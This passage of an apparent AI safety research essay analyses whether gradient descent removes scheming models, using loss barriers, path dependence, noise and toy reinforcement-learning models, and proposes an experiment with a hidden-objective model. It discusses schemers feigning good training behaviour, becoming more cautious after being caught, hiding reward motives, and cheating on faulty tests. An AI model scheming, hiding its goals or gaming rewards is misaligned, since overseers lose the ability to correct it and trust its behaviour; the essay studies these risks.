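For training to "find a way" to remove the schemer, a low-loss path must exist and training must follow it before the run ends. Such paths exist between image classifiers, even ones that rely on different mechanisms, but the larger classifiers became confined to one region early in training.

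Confinement also weakens a reply to the counting argument. That argument says training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals lead to scheming than to other ways of performing well. Carlsmith supposes that schemer-like goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1, and that each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals. About 100 steps would then be enough to select a non-schemer. This reply works only while the steps can still select non-schemers over schemers, which they can't do once the network is confined to a basin that contains only schemers.

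### High and low path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of training. When it is high, small changes in training lead to models that generalize differently, and checking a model halfway through training predicts its final properties. When it is low, similar runs converge on the same result, and late training can replace what earlier training produced. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about whether path dependence is high or low, and assumed without proof that its various signs are correlated.

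One of their signs of high path dependence closely resembles a pair of basins. Models fall into distinct clusters early in training, and a small push towards the other cluster fades, while a strong one moves the model over a ridge permanently. They also list an abundance of low-loss paths between dissimilar solutions as a sign of low path dependence, but this is weak evidence if training does not follow those paths.

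Low path dependence would not guarantee that training selects the solution with the lower loss either. Carlsmith discusses work by Mingard and colleagues, who found that in some settings SGD behaves roughly as if it drew random networks until one performed as well as the trained network. Such a process would not depend on the path, but it would favor solutions that take up more of parameter space. A loss gap of 0.0001 would matter only if the required performance were specified that precisely.

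Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, propose that a motivation gains influence when the behavior it causes leads training to reinforce it, and that its starting probability also matters. They suggest that speed might favor models that pursue reward directly over schemers, but expect some less successful motivations to survive because developers won't optimize behavior arbitrarily hard. They also say their model will be of little use if path dependence is strong. For example, an AI that early penalties discouraged from one form of cheating might never try a subtler version that would get more reward. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), adds that the model omits the effects of an AI's own reflection and many of the concrete ways motivations arise.

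### A high barrier and weak noise

If a high barrier separates the schemer from the honest model and the noise is weak, the network stays in whichever basin it entered, so the outcome depends on early training. With a noise temperature of 0.001 and a loss gap of 0.0001, the exponent in the escape time is only 0.1 larger for the honest model than for the schemer.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) also describes schemers as stable, but for a different reason. In that account, a schemer performs equally well in training whatever its ultimate goal is, so the gradient doesn't change the goal. The loss is then flat in the directions that change the goal, with no barrier. Even a slight slope can move a network along a flat direction, and the loss penalty for scheming might provide one. If there were a barrier, the same slope would only shift the minimum a little.

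Hubinger expects that retraining a schemer after catching it misbehaving would mostly make it more cautious, because waiting for a safer opportunity is a smaller change than replacing its whole way of working. If that is right, training would produce a better schemer in the same basin.

### A barrier that noise can cross

If noise can carry training across the barrier, training can in principle select between the two models, but the time-budget bound limits the effect of a small loss gap. For a gap of δ = 0.0001 and a million relaxation times, the odds favor the honest model by at most 1.03 to 1 with a barrier of 0.05 and about 16 to 1 with a barrier of 0.0005.

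A small difference in flatness could outweigh the gap in loss. With the barrier of 0.05, uniform noise and the lowest useful temperature, the honest model loses its advantage if the schemer's basin is 0.006% flatter in each of 1,000 directions.

The schemer's simpler goal may matter more than Carlsmith's percentages suggest, because the width of a basin depends on the number of flatter directions, not their share of the total. A saving of 0.0001% of the parameters is a much smaller fraction than 0.1% of the computation, but in a trillion-parameter model it is a million parameters. In some of Carlsmith's other calculations, the saving is only about 100 parameters. If even that halved the curvature in 100 directions, it would multiply the schemer's long-run odds under uniform noise by 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵.

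However, it is unclear whether a schemer's basin would be flatter overall, since the network also has to store the machinery for its extra reasoning. And if the noise is proportional to the curvature, only the curvature along the escape route matters. No one seems to know which of the two models this would favor.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) describes a similar trade-off in Bayesian learning, where a simpler but less accurate solution can be more probable than a more accurate one. In the standard approximation, a solution's score after m data points is mL + λ ln m, where L is its loss and λ measures its effective complexity. The solution with the lowest score is the most probable. If the loss gap is 0.0001, the simpler solution is favored after a million data points when its λ is lower by more than about 7. After a billion, its λ must be lower by more than about 4,800. SGD need not behave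 like an ideal Bayesian learner, but a small loss gap does not by itself determine which solution it reaches either.

Carlsmith also considers whether SGD might be biased toward faster models apart from any effect of speed on reward. In the escape theories, such a bias would have to come from differences in curvature or noise, and nothing in them connects faster computation with flatter minima.

### No barrier

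If there is no barrier, even a small cost can gradually push the network towards honesty. Whether there is one may depend on how well a network performs when it is partly honest and partly scheming. In a simple model, let a be the strength of a direct motive to do the task and b the strength of the strategic reasoning. Both lie between 0 and 1, and good performance requires a + b = 1. The strategic reasoning adds δb to the loss, and interference between the two adds c·ab. The loss on the way from the schemer (b = 1) to the honest model (b = 0) is then

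L = c·b(1 − b) + δb

If the interference from mixing the two motives, c, is at most the speed penalty, δ, the loss falls all the way from the schemer to the honest model. If c is larger, there is a barrier of (c − δ)²/(4c). With δ = 0.0001 and c = 0.004, the barrier is about 0.001, and the odds for the honest model are at most about 4 to 1 after a million relaxation times. A tiny speed penalty therefore removes the barrier only if the interference is at least as small.

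Carlsmith raises the same difficulty about the opposite change, arguing that SGD can turn an ordinary model into a schemer only if the small steps along the way improve the reward.

There are some reasons to expect a smooth path to a non-schemer. Carlsmith suggests that a schemer could store the conclusion "do well in training" instead of deriving it each time. SGD might then fix that conclusion in place and discard the goals that led to it. Mallen and Shlegeris similarly suggest that a schemer that only ever pursues reward in training might lose its other tendencies through disuse.

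The change could be especially small for a model that already cares about reward. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) compares models that want reward in the current episode with models that want it more broadly, such as for all copies of themselves. These motives share most of their structure, so a small change in the weights might turn the broader motive into the narrower one. But training could also teach a model to hide the broader motive. The post's tentative estimates for near-future reward-seekers are 55% for the narrow motive, 25% for a broad motive that the model protects during training, and 20% for a broad motive that it doesn't protect.

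Even a smooth path can take too long to follow, as with the drift along level valleys. If the loss falls by only 0.0001 over a distance of 10, plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1 would need about 10 million steps to cover that distance.

A similar delay appears in Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* (2026). Geodesic, an AI safety research group, models reinforcement learning as a choice among options with adjustable probabilities. Each option has a score, and the score changes at a rate equal to the option's probability times the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. Suppose that the options are an honest motive with a reward of 1 and a scheming motive with a reward of 1 − δ. If p is the probability of the honest motive, then

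d/dt ln[p/(1 − p)] = 2δ · p(1 − p)

The probability of the honest motive always rises, but slowly. For δ = 0.001, it takes about 6,600 units of time to rise from 10% to 50%, and about 54,000 to rise from 1% to 50%. By the same equation, a model that earns 1 for success and 0 for failure raises its success rate from 10% to 50% in 6.6 units. A motive that earns slightly less reward can thus persist for a thousand times as long as the task takes to learn, even with no barrier protecting it.

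### A choice made early

Training may also settle on a motive before separate basins exist. In that case, the final loss gap matters less than how likely each motive is at that point and how small differences in training change those likelihoods. In Geodesic's model, if two motives earn the same reward and there is also a worse option, the motive that starts out more likely pulls further ahead. If the two start out equally likely, random sampling in the first few steps can decide which one wins. Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that language models behave the same way.

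Carlsmith gives a reason why the extra computation that scheming requires might matter more at this stage. A weak model has little capacity to spare, so long-term planning would take a larger share of it. But a model cannot scheme until it understands that it is in training, so if it settles into a basin before then, it has not yet spent any computation on scheming. Early training would instead select between goals that will later motivate scheming and goals that won't, and speed may have little effect on that selection.

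Developers could try to influence this choice. Carlsmith suggests training the model on deliberately difficult cases before it understands its situation, when it would still act openly on any bad goals. But it may be hard to cover all the relevant goals or to tell when that understanding appears. A model pretrained on text may already be close to understanding its situation. Reinforcement learning after pretraining also changes the loss landscape, so its first steps could reopen the choice.

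### Cheaper schemers and dishonest replacements

Even where the schemer's overhead influences training, the result may be a more efficient schemer. A schemer could store its conclusions and, as Mallen and Shlegeris point out, rely on fast habits for ordinary tasks. Reducing the overhead also weakens the pressure to remove the rest. If the schemer cuts its overhead by 90%, drifting to the honest model along a smooth path of the same length takes ten times as long.

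Training can also favor reasoning that takes more computation when that reasoning is useful. In the toy model in *Physics of RL* (2026), more varied training makes explicit reasoning about reward more likely to become dominant, even if it starts with a low probability. An honest model could benefit from general planning too, so this doesn't favor schemers in particular. But a model that uses more computation won't necessarily have a higher loss.

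The most serious objection is that the honest model may not have the lower loss. As Mallen and Shlegeris explain, if the reward signal is flawed, a model can sometimes get more reward by ignoring what its developers want, for example by cheating on a faulty test. A schemer might take that reward, which an honest model would give up. The schemer would then have the lower loss, and a training process that compared the two perfectly would remove the honest model. Even if training did remove a schemer for being slow, the replacement could be a model that pursues only reward, which is not necessarily honest either.

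Carlsmith suggests that developers could put schemers at a greater disadvantage by adding time pressure, allowing less computation and setting traps that are harder to recognize. Hubinger agrees that deceptive models' only disadvantage is speed, but doubts that developers can make much use of it. He cites a translation experiment in which the smallest models that fitted the training data performed worst on new data, and takes this as evidence that strongly favoring speed would make models less capable.

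Path dependence protects an honest model as much as a deceptive one. If barriers confine a network early, a model that becomes honest is likely to stay honest, and Hebbar and Hubinger note that checks made midway through training become more reliable. Whether confinement makes scheming less likely depends on which model a direct comparison would favor. Carlsmith thinks it would favor non-schemers, so he considers scheming more likely if the path matters. Hubinger expects simplicity to favor schemers when the path doesn't matter, so on that view confinement could keep an honest model from becoming a schemer.

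### The missing measurement

No one seems to have measured a barrier between two models with different goals. The closest experiments compared image classifiers that relied on different cues and text classifiers that used different strategies, but none of these models had long-term goals. Geodesic describes a 2026 experiment by Barzdukas and colleagues, who built language models with a mixture of behavior patterns and then applied reinforcement learning. The results resembled the toy model's, but the language models were artificial and the experiment concerned the starting mixture, not barriers.

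A direct test could start with two copies of one language model. Researchers would train them to behave alike in training but differently elsewhere, and make one use extra computation on a hidden objective. They would then search for a low-loss path between the two and continue ordinary training from the copy that uses more computation. The path would give an upper limit on the barrier, and the continued run would show whether training removes the hidden objective, reduces the computation it uses, or leaves it in place.
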